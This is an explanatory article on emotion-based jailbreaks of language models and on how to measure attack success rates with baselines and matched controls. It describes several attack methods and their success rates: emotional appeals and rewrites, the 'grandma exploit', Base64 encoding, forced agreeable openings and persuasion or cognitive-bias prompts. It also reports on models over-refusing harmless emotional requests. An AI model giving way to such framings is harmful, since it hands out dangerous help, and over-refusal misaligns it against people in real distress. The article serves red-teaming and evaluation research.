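# Emotion-based jailbreaks of language models and how attack success rates should be measured

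## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the parts of a jailbreak test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a wide range of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do harm. Developers therefore train them to decline certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer one of those requests anyway. In an emotion-based jailbreak, the user pleads, describes a crisis, or appeals to guilt or fear, and makes the harmful request within that emotional appeal or right after it.

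Researchers usually summarize how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested cases that count as successes. The ASR depends on the attack, but also on the choice of requests, the model's settings and the standard for calling a response a success.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind (pretraining). Its developers then train it to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with ideal answers, include some harmful prompts whose ideal answer is a refusal, and adjust the model so that each word of the ideal answer becomes more probable given the prompt and the words before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a model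 will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals make up only about 5% of the training examples.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well. For years, training rewarded a yes-or-no decision to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes why that is brittle. It reports that o3, a model trained in this way, received two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious. Refusals of this kind depend on how a request is worded, which is why emotional wording might be expected to matter.

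OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5. The reward is now a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero, while a general and harmless answer can score higher than a flat refusal. Yuan and colleagues report better safety on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. Because a model trained this way may answer safely without refusing, a tester who counts every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak will overstate the harm.

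Two models that refuse equally often may compute their refusals differently. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how a model computes a refusal. No method met all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

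Training is only part of a commercial chatbot's protection. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level defences, which alter the model, from system-level defences, such as input and output filters. Testing a company's chat product measures both together, while testing a downloaded model on its own measures only the model-level defences. Filters may add little protection. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested three filters on jailbreak prompts and found that they reduced the ASR by 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points.

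### Jailbreaks and two proposed causes

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Such a prompt can get a model to give a detailed answer to a dangerous question that it refuses when the question is asked alone. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give a more formal definition, in which an attacker has a prompt P asking for something the model's makers trained it to avoid, and submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to P. Both definitions compare the model's response to the modified prompt with its response to the original, so an attack doesn't count as a jailbreak if the model would have answered P anyway.

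Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and most later work starts from them.

They call the first *competing objectives*. A chatbot's training rewards it for producing plausible text, for following instructions and for being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these goals conflict. One of their attacks tells the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. After that opening, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation, so the model goes on to give the harmful answer.

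The second is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The standard example is a harmful request written in Base64, a scheme for encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The attack succeeded on 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read Base64, and on 34% of requests to the more capable GPT-4, which could. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the same weakness to safety training on limited data, which leaves the model fitted to the patterns in that data.

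Wei and colleagues offered the two causes as hypotheses and tested them from outside, since they could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude. Their most useful check was to disable the part of an attack thought to make it work while keeping its overall form. Replacing the agreeable opening phrase with a bland greeting reduced the success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%. A second attack set rules that prohibited the usual wording of a refusal, and inverting those rules reduced the success rate from 25% to zero. These altered attacks are control conditions, and a test of emotional prompts needs them just as much. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers do not understand well why particular attacks succeed.

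### One test from request to tally

A jailbreak test begins with a *base request*, the harmful request in plain form. Testers often take base requests from a public collection. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text only and 110 involving an image. Mazeika and colleagues chose behaviours for HarmBench that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry out.

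The *target model* is the model under test together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and its generation settings. The definition includes these settings because they alone can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum response length could shift the ASR by up to 30% when researchers scored responses by searching for set phrases, and earlier papers had not used a standard length.

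The tester then applies the attack to the base request, sends the result to the target model, and passes the response to a *judge*, which is a person, a rule or another language model that decides whether the response counts as a success. Finally, the tester counts the successes.

ASR = successes / cases

A case here is one base request under one attack, with one response. Allowing several attempts at each request changes what the ASR means, so a published ASR needs to include its definition of a case.

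A jailbreak test also needs a *baseline rate*, which is the same fraction for the base requests with no attack applied. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, used 264 base requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm. The requests were first sent unchanged to eight openly downloadable models. They were then transformed with known jailbreak techniques and sent again, each time in a fresh conversation with matching settings. A panel of language models judged 11.08% of responses unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one. The attacks therefore added 7.57 percentage points, and reporting only the 18.65% would overstate their effect.

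The attacks affected two types of harm differently, even though the rates of unsafe responses under attack were similar. For requests about violent crime, the rate rose from a baseline of 1.56% to 16.67% under attack. For requests for sexual content, it fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%.

A baseline rate also depends on how the tester chose the requests. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had already drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve screening models, which nearly guarantees a baseline above zero. Wei and colleagues did the reverse for their larger set of 317 requests, keeping only those that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined. On their smaller set of 32, GPT-4 answered one of the plain requests (3%). With no attack, Zou and colleagues measured rates of 8.0% for GPT-4, 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and zero for two versions of Claude on 388 AdvBench behaviours. Each of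 these figures applies to one set of requests, one configuration and one judge, so none can be taken as GPT-4's general baseline rate.

Judges also misclassify many responses. Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge labeled 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Maple and colleagues therefore warn against treating their absolute rates as precise.

### Reading the gap between two rates

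Suppose a tester draws 400 base requests and splits them in half at random. The tester sends one half to the target model unchanged and the other half with an emotional paragraph attached to each request. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Cases | Successes | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional paragraph added | 200 | 12 | 6% | 12 / 188 = 0.064 |
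| Base request alone | 200 | 6 | 3% | 6 / 194 = 0.031 |

The *percentage-point difference* between the rates is 6 − 3 = 3 points, and their *ratio* is 6 / 3 = 2. Both are correct, but "doubles the success rate" sounds alarming while "three more successes per hundred requests" sounds minor, so readers need both rates to judge either phrase.

The *odds ratio* is the odds of success in one condition divided by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. Odds are successes divided by failures, whereas a rate is successes divided by all cases. Dividing the odds in the first row by the odds in the second gives an odds ratio of 2.06. When successes are rare, odds and rates are nearly equal, so the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates. At higher rates the difference is larger. If the rate doubles from 30% to 60%, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.5, which gives an odds ratio of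 3.5 even though success is only twice as likely. Researchers still use odds ratios because common statistical models produce them and because they have no upper limit, whereas a rate of 60% cannot double.

Twelve successes against six could be luck. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the measured value, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ cases, the usual approximation is

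(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

which here gives −1.1 to +7.1 percentage points. The matching interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 5.6. The data are therefore compatible with an emotional paragraph that does nothing, with one that slightly strengthens refusals, and with one that adds seven successes per hundred requests.

The *p-value*, another way to express this uncertainty, is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the emotional paragraph made no difference. The standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.15, and Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, gives about 0.23. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. That does not show that the paragraph is harmless. With ten times as many cases and the same two percentages,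 the interval would narrow to between 1.7 and 4.3 points and p would fall far below 0.001.

The same arithmetic works on published results, including the control conditions of Wei and colleagues. With 32 requests, their 22% and 6% for the agreeable opening phrase are seven successes against two. Every request went through both versions, so the right test looks only at the requests where the two versions gave different outcomes. The published rates do not identify those requests, but every possible arrangement gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.18. The attack with the rules about wording did better, with eight successes against none and p of about 0.008. The support for competing objectives on GPT-4 is thus solid for one attack and suggestive for the other. (On Claude v1.3 the opening-phrase attack never worked in either version.)

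A statistically significant difference between two attack success rates (ASRs) is not enough to show that one attack is better, because the rates must also measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a new attack that scores 65% against 40% for an old one. The new attack scored higher on those particular cases, but calling it better is a claim about the true rates behind the measurements, which requires at least a significance test. The paper compares a careless ASR comparison to a drug trial that sets two-year survival on the new treatment against three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

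A claim that emotional content weakens a model's refusals has to meet the same standard. Testing it requires deciding which baseline and control condition to compare the success rate with, and what result would show the effect.

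## What makes a jailbreak emotion-based

The right control condition for an emotional prompt depends on how the prompt uses emotion. Suppose a restaurant instructs its chatbot to keep a sauce recipe secret. A user who says their dying father longs to taste the sauce again is making an *emotional appeal*, which offers a claimed feeling or plight as a reason to comply. A user who demands the recipe in capital letters and angry language, but gives no reason to share it, is using *emotional tone*. *Emotional priming* places unrelated emotional text before the request. For example, a user might give a vivid account of a car crash, then ask a plainly worded question about the sauce.

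If all three attempts worked, they would point to different weaknesses. The first might work because the chatbot complies when given any plausible excuse, the second because its safety training doesn't carry over to unusual wording, and the third because upsetting text makes it less likely to refuse any request.

### Isolating each use of emotion

In an appeal, the emotion belongs to the user or to someone the user describes. Comparing the appeal with the base request doesn't isolate the emotion's effect, because the appeal also adds a reason. A better control replaces the dying father with an unemotional reason of similar length, such as a cookbook the user is writing.

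In *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly*, Xun, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a design of this kind on models that accept images and reason in writing before they answer. They sent each harmful request directly, then with a rational excuse, then with the same excuse rewritten emotionally. The gap between the last two versions measures what the emotional rewriting adds, but it doesn't separate appeal from tone. One of the two emotional styles is affectionate and pleading. The other is rude and impatient, and some of its sample phrases also reproach the model by accusing it of hiding the truth.

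The same overlap affects work that sets out to study tone alone. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful prompts in eleven styles, including fearful, sad, pleading, flattering and threatening, and describe the changes as stylistic ones that preserve meaning. But a plea or a threat is hard to write without implying a reason to comply. They also mainly compare the rewrites with the original prompts, so their results include any effect of rewording itself. Curious rewrites, which express little emotion, succeeded about as often as fearful ones. A test of tone therefore needs a neutral rewording of each request as a control. Panda and Rai produced something close to this when they tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 restates each styled prompt in neutral language.

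Priming is easier to isolate because the request can stay the same. In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) placed first-person stories of events such as a hurricane or a home invasion in the system prompt, then sent unchanged AdvBench requests as the user's message. The emotion belongs to the story's narrator, although a model that receives the story as its system prompt may treat it as a description of itself. The controls were two unemotional texts, one about a two-chamber legislature and one about vacuum instructions. They averaged 203 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 200 for the whole set of texts, so length is unlikely to explain any difference in results. But the legislature text differs from a hurricane story in form as well as emotion, because it isn't a story. The six calming scenarios in the same experiment are closer in form.

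Any of these uses of emotion can also build up over a conversation, as a user flatters the model, presses it or tries to make it feel guilty. Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, describe such multi-turn attacks as manipulating the model's own "psychological state". A simpler explanation for their success is that the user kept asking. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), a study of how models change their answers to multiple-choice questions, controls for repetition. Each persuasive message asserts an answer and adds an appeal, while a repetition condition asserts the same answer without an appeal. Tests of emotional conversations need a similar control, in which the user makes the same number of requests over the same number of turns without the emotional appeals.

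| Form | Whose emotion | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | The user's, or that of someone the user describes | The same request with an unemotional reason of similar length |
| Emotional tone | The user's, shown only in the wording | A neutral rewording of the same request |
| Emotional priming | A narrator's, or one attributed to the model | An unemotional text of the same length, form and position |
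| Multi-turn pressure | The user's, or one attributed to the model, such as guilt | An equally long conversation in which the user repeats the request without emotion |

### Emotion as one kind of persuasion

An emotional appeal is a form of persuasion, so a result that looks like an effect of emotion may be an effect of persuasion in general. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) draws on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 persuasion techniques under 13 strategies. Only three techniques are classed as emotion-based: positive emotional appeal, negative emotional appeal and storytelling. Logical appeal is information-based, and endorsement by an authority is credibility-based. Some techniques that many people would call emotional also fall under other strategies. Compliments and appeals to loyalty are relationship-based,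 time pressure is scarcity-based, and threats have their own strategy. The paper also lists priming, but groups it with anchoring and framing as a way to exploit biases in handling information.

To compare the techniques, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using a named technique. They started with 42 requests, three in each of 14 risk categories, and produced 20 versions of each request for each technique, 33,600 prompts in all. The target model, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, blocked the original requests. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats generally did worse.

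To attribute a jailbreak's success to emotion, a study has to show that an emotional version of a request does better than an equally persuasive unemotional version. Testing only the negative emotional appeals against the plain requests would not have shown this. Because the plain requests never succeeded, any success would have looked like an effect of emotion, but unemotional arguments also got past the model's refusals.

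How well emotional appeals work compared with logical ones could also depend on the type of request. Negative emotional appeal worked better on requests about political campaigning than on requests that involved practising law without authorization, and logical appeal showed the opposite pattern. A test limited to one of these categories would give a misleading ranking of the two techniques.

Rewriting a prompt can change the request as well as the argument for it. One successful prompt that Zeng and colleagues give as an example of negative emotional appeal emphasizes the suffering that homemade explosives cause, but its request is only for a high-level description of the chemistry. The limited request may have contributed as much to its success as the emotional appeal. Zeng and colleagues checked their prompts and found that 92.9% applied the intended technique correctly, but a prompt can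 pass that check even if its request is milder than the original.

Zeng and colleagues' headline success rate, at least 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is even weaker evidence about emotion. In that experiment, they ran each request through all 40 techniques up to ten times and counted it as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. Kuznetsov and colleagues nevertheless cite the figure when they discuss emotional manipulation as a means of attack.

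Attackers also mix techniques. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, note that people often combine appeals to emotion, logic and credibility when persuading others. When they tested pairs of cognitive biases in jailbreak prompts, some pairs worked better than either bias alone, while in others the biases interfered with each other. We therefore can't tell how much each technique contributed to a combined prompt's success without testing them separately.

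Role-play and fictional framing are related attacks that need no persuasion. In role-play, the user tells the model to act as a certain person, and in fictional framing, the user places the request inside an imaginary scene. *Dagger Behind Smile* (2025) presents a fictional framing with a happy ending, on the theory that models respond more readily to positive text. Nobody in the exchange offers a feeling as a reason to comply, so under the definitions used here the attack is fiction with a positive tone. The control would be the same story with a flat or unhappy ending. However, Zeng and colleagues class storytelling as emotion-based, so a reviewer following their scheme might count the attack as emotional.

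### Hard cases

The best-known emotional jailbreak is hard to classify. In April 2023, a user asked Clyde, a chatbot on the messaging platform Discord, to play a beloved dead grandmother who used to recount dangerous instructions at bedtime. The technology site Gizmodo attributed the trick to asking a bot to pretend to be someone else. Zeng and colleagues call the trick an emotional appeal and explicitly contrast it with role-play. The OECD incident database entry *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023) attributes it to prompt injection, a broad term for input that makes a system disregard its instructions.

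The prompt combines affection, role-play and fiction, so its success alone can't settle the disagreement. A tester could independently vary whether the user expresses grief and whether the user assigns the chatbot a role. Comparing the four resulting prompts would show whether grief adds anything to the role-play and whether it works without it. Varying whether the prompt includes the bedtime story would make eight prompts.

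A person in a real emergency may send a message that looks just like an attack. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets might ask what dose is dangerous, and the answer could help someone treat a poisoning or cause one. The parent's message meets the definition of an emotional appeal, but a helpful reply is not a jailbreak, because the emergency changes what a good answer would be. Testers can avoid most of this ambiguity by choosing base requests that no personal circumstances would justify answering.

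They should still include harmless emotional requests, because emotion can make a model more likely to refuse them. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a first-person statement of feeling to 512 harmful and harmless requests from four public collections, without changing the task. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 17.19% to 21.35%. It complied with none of the harmful requests, with or without the added emotion. In some cases, a model that had answered the plain request responded to the emotional one with reassurance and no answer. Training a model to treat emotional messages as suspect could make this over-refusal worse, which would harm people in distress.

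Urgency is hard to classify because a message can be urgent without expressing any feeling. If a user says only that they need the answer within ten minutes, Zeng and colleagues would call this time pressure, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) likewise separates urgency from emotional persuasion. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) lists urgency as a separate tactic but places it under a broader heading that also covers fictional and emotionally charged scenarios. Under the definitions used here, a bare deadline is not emotional, but a deadline that exists because someone's life is in danger is an emotional appeal, even if stated flatly, because the user offers a plight as the reason to comply. Comparing attack success rates for the two kinds of deadline would show how much the danger adds to the effect of time pressure.

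A threat to shut down or delete the model is not an emotional appeal either, because the user offers a consequence as the reason to comply and claims no feeling or plight. If the wording is angry, the threat also has an emotional tone. Calling the threat emotional because it might frighten the model would make the classification depend on whether models can be frightened, which nobody has established. A tester could replace the threatened penalty with a promised reward, and if the two worked equally well, fear would be a poor explanation. A user who says that they themselves will come to harm unless the model answers is making an emotional appeal, because they claim a plight.

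### What "inducing an emotional state" can mean

Several of these papers say or imply that emotional text puts a model into an emotional state. Researchers can define "emotional state" in measurable terms without assuming that models feel anything, but they have used the term for three different measurements.

In the simplest sense, a jailbreak is emotion-based if adding emotional text changes the model's output. In *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) added emotional sentences to ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. Sentences meant to motivate improved performance on language-understanding tasks by 13.88%, and sentences meant to distress reduced it by 10.13%. Li and colleagues compare the mechanism to dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards, but their performance figures support only the narrower claim that the added text changes how well the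 models do. They also averaged the models' numerical representations of the motivating sentences and converted the average back into text. They report that the resulting strings of word fragments, which no reader would recognize as emotional, could improve performance too. In a jailbreak test, a higher success rate after an emotional paragraph shows that the paragraph changes how often the model complies. That may be all a safety team needs to know, but it isn't evidence that the paragraph works by producing an emotional state in the model.

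A second measurement uses psychological questionnaires. Kuznetsov and colleagues turned the items of five standard scales, for conditions such as anxiety and depression, into questions with fixed answers. They calculated the probability that a model would produce each answer and combined the probabilities into a score. A higher distress score is evidence that the preceding text made the model's output more like a distressed person's. Kuznetsov and colleagues state that this doesn't presuppose that the model experiences anything. The effect is unsurprising, since a model trained to continue text should assign more probability to anxious answers after a story about an ambush. The researchers found that the scores correlated strongly with attack success across the different texts. The correlation doesn't show that the state measured by the questionnaires caused the compliance, because the stories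 could have changed both independently.

The third measurement uses the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Miao and colleagues found a direction in these numbers that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. In both models they studied, adding a statement of feeling to harmless requests moved them along this direction towards refusal. This supports the claim that emotional text alters computation connected with refusing, but it doesn't identify an emotion, because the direction represents refusal.

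To show that such a shift causes the change in behaviour, researchers have to reverse it and see whether the behaviour changes back. When Miao and colleagues reversed the shift along this single direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate for harmless emotional requests stayed at 21.35%. Reversing the average change in a set of internal features related to refusal lowered the rate to 18.75%. But reversing a random direction lowered it to 19.53%, so most of that fall may have come simply from disturbing the model.

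## Experiments that put emotion into the request

Several papers report that emotional or manipulative prompts defeat safety training, with success rates close to 90%. Measuring how much of such a rate is due to emotion requires a matched control. Xun and colleagues included one when they tested the EmoAgent attack on models that accept images.

### EmoAgent: emotion on top of an excuse

Xun and colleagues tested eight open models and four commercial ones: GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The base requests came from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection that pairs text with risky images in 13 categories. Each commercial model received 10 requests per category, or 130 in all. The paper doesn't give the number for the open models. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the responses.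 A response counted as a success only if it complied with the harmful intent, not if it merely described the image.

In symbols, the three versions of each base request q are as follows, where R adds a rational excuse, such as an educational purpose, and A rewrites the result in an emotional style:

- Direct request: q
- Rational excuse: R(q)
- Emotional version: A(R(q))

The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the excuses and then the emotional versions, one pleading and one irritable. The comparison relevant to emotion is between A(R(q)) and R(q). The table shows success rates in percent, with averages that weight each model equally.

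| Target model | Direct | Rational excuse | Pleading | Irritable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 35.1 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7 | 35.6 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| o4-mini | 7.3 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.1 | 43.8 | 74.4 | 78.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.7 | 28.1 | 48.7 | 52.9 |
| Average of four commercial models | 15.2 | 29.2 | 48.4 | 49.1 |

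On the open models, the excuse raised the average success rate by 29 points, and the emotional rewriting raised it by another 24 points. Without the excuse condition, the full 53-point increase would have looked like an effect of emotion.

Both emotional styles had higher success rates than the excuse alone on all twelve models, by between 3.6 points (the irritable style on o4-mini) and 37.5 points (the same style on the open model Keye-VL-8B). Neither style was reliably better. In Xun and colleagues' results, the pleading style was ahead on two of the four commercial models and four of the eight open models, although they write that the irritable style always had the highest success rate on open models.

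Rewriting the excuse in an emotional style changed more than its emotion, and the gap between the two versions reflects all of those changes. Xun and colleagues defined a prompt's emotional intensity as the proportion of it made up of markers such as interjections, repeated punctuation, stretched spellings, emoji and alternating capitals. On Keye-VL-8B, success rates rose for both styles as intensity went from low to medium to high. Because these markers also make the text look stranger, the rise is weaker evidence that emotion was the cause than a steady rise would normally be. Safety training may not cover text that looks like this, whatever feeling it expresses. Testing an unemotional excuse with the same odd spelling and punctuation, and an emotional one in ordinary spelling, could separate these explanations.

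The experiment also lacks a version with emotion but no excuse, A(q), so it can't show whether emotion works alone or only makes an excuse more effective.

When DeepSeek-R1 produced several candidate rewrites, EmoAgent chose among them by how well they preserved the meaning and matched the intended intensity. It did not check which candidate got the target model to comply, so the emotional prompts did not benefit from trial and error against the target models.

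The choice of judge also affected the result. Xun and colleagues had GPT-4o score the harmfulness of responses from four open models on a scale from 0 to 5. For three of the models, both emotional styles scored higher than the excuse. For GLM-4.1V-9B, the excuse averaged 4.71, the pleading style 4.26 and the irritable style 4.79. With Llama Guard as the judge, pleading had raised that model's success rate from 77.7% to 93.9%. The two results conflict on whether pleading made the responses more harmful, although an average score and a success rate measure different things.

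The samples for the commercial models were small, with 130 requests per condition. On GPT-4o, the pleading style's advantage over the excuse was 20.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 33 points. On o4-mini, the advantage was 4.5 points, with an interval of about −3 to +12, so the data are compatible with no effect. These intervals treat the two conditions as independent samples because the paper doesn't report outcomes for individual requests.

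The published percentages also don't fit the stated sample size. A success rate on 130 requests must be a whole number divided by 130, but GPT-4o's direct rate of 18.74% falls between 24 successes (18.46%) and 25 (19.23%). Only one of the sixteen rates for commercial models matches a possible count, even allowing for truncated decimals. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such figures, but the paper doesn't describe repeated runs.

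Xun and colleagues also broke down the pleading style's results on Keye-VL-8B by category. Success rates ranged from 79.2% for physical harm to 99.7% for health consultation, and also exceeded 98% for financial advice and legal opinions. The researchers suggest that emotional persuasion is especially effective where a model has to make nuanced judgements. But they give no category results for the excuse alone, so the differences may arise because models answer requests for advice more readily, with or without emotion.

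Another test used a different set of requests, HADES, to compare EmoAgent with two image-based attacks on ten models. On GPT-4o, EmoAgent's irritable style succeeded 60.0% of the time and the better image-based attack 56.6%. This test had no excuse condition, so it doesn't show how much of EmoAgent's success came from emotion.

### Three measures beyond the success rate

A model that reasons in writing can produce harmful content in its reasoning even if its final answer is a refusal. It can also recognize a danger in its reasoning and then answer anyway. Xun and colleagues introduced measures for both problems, along with one for refusals that change with the wording of the request:

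- *Risk-Reasoning Stealth Score* (RRSS) = refusals with harmful reasoning behind them / all refusals
- *Risk-Visual Neglect Rate* (RVNR) = harmful answers despite recognizing the risk in the image / all responses that recognize that risk
- *Refusal Attitude Inconsistency* (RAIC) = direct refusals that change when the request is reworded / all direct refusals

Averaging the published results for the eight open models gives these percentages:

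| Measure | Direct | Rational excuse | Pleading | Irritable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning behind a refusal (RRSS) | 3.8 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Harmful answer despite recognized risk (RVNR) | 23.7 | 73.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| Inconsistent refusal (RAIC) | – | 41.7 | 78.6 | 79.6 |

The RRSS, the share of refusals with harmful reasoning behind them, rises under emotional prompts, but these prompts also lead to far fewer refusals. For the open model Kimi-VL-A3B, the RRSS rose from 6.27% for direct requests to 10.34% in the irritable style, while the share of requests without a successful attack fell from 64.9% to 1.49%. If all of those responses were refusals, refusals with harmful reasoning behind them fell from about 4.1% of all requests to about 0.15%, because the model was giving openly harmful answers instead. A study that uses the RRSS should therefore also report the number of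 refusals.

Xun and colleagues interpret the RVNR as evidence that emotional tone overrides a model's recognition of danger. Their control condition suggests that the excuse accounts for most of the effect. It raised the average by 50 points, and emotion added about 12 more. On R1-OneVision, adding emotion lowered the rate from 88.3% with the excuse alone to 87.2% in the pleading style and 79.7% in the irritable style. Xun and colleagues omit the RRSS for commercial models because they couldn't see the models' reasoning. They report the RVNR for these models without explanation, although it also depends on that reasoning.

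The RAIC largely duplicates the information in the success rate. On Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the direct requests failed 78.9% of the time, and adding an excuse raised the success rate by 22.7 points. If every additional success came from a request that the model had previously refused, the RAIC would be 22.7 / 78.9, or 28.7%, and the published value is 28.74%. The same calculation comes within 11 points of the published value for every model and prompt style.

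The RAIC also needs its own baseline. The open models generated text at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt can produce different responses, and some refused requests would succeed on a second try with no change in wording. Sending the direct requests again would show how many refusals change by chance. Only changes beyond that number would count as an effect of the excuse or the emotion.

### Attacks that combine techniques

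CognitiveAttack, which Yang and colleagues used to study combinations of cognitive biases, has a higher average success rate than most earlier attacks, but its results don't isolate the effect of emotion. A language model trained to write jailbreak prompts selects from 154 biases and rewrites each request around one or more of them. Yang and colleagues tested it on 30 models with requests from HarmBench. A GPT model rated the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

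The average success rate was 7.7% for the unmodified requests, 31.6% for the persuasion method of Zeng and colleagues, which draws on 40 techniques, and 60.1% for CognitiveAttack. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their model to produce rewrites that get past safeguards, so CognitiveAttack's advantage over the earlier method may come from that training as well as from combining biases.

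The biases that appeared most often in successful prompts were the hot-hand fallacy, which is expecting a streak to continue (33.5%), confirmation bias (28.7%), and authority bias (26.8%). None of these is an emotion. The percentages don't show which bias was most effective, because they leave out how often each appeared in prompts that failed.

A published result for "persuasion" may involve no emotional appeals, in which case it is not evidence about emotion. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a collection of requests based on US criminal law, used only the five most successful techniques from Zeng and colleagues' method, none of which is an emotional appeal: evidence-based persuasion, expert endorsement, misrepresentation, authority endorsement and logical appeal. It counted the best result among the five for each request.

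Two other high success rates also come from composite attacks. *Dagger Behind Smile* reports an average of 88.79% for an attack that uses a story template with a happy ending and takes up to two turns. Liu and Lin report a mean of 88.1% for a multi-turn attack that first profiles the target model's apparent personality, then chooses a form of psychological pressure to match it.

### Matched controls in the Wharton experiments

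Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have run larger experiments on persuasion. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, using requests for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, 126,000 in total.

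A language model rated each response as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the comparison with human raters covered 70 conversations, and the headline rates count both partial and full compliance.

Across all the conversations, compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, published in July 2026, describes this same experiment, so it is not a separate replication. The results for each principle were:

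| Principle | Difference in the persuasive version | Control (%) | Persuasive (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier request | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has put more effort into helping the model | 24 | 31 | 7 |
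| Scarcity | Time is about to run out | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Unity | A family member asks, not a stranger | 23 | 45 | 22 |

The seven controls were tested on the same models and substances, but their compliance rates range from 19% to 57%. The context around a request can therefore change compliance by as much as 38 points without any persuasion principle. With a single shared control, researchers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of persuasion. For example, the flattering prompt's 26% is higher than its own control's rate, but comparing it with the scarcity control's 54% would make flattery appear to reduce compliance.

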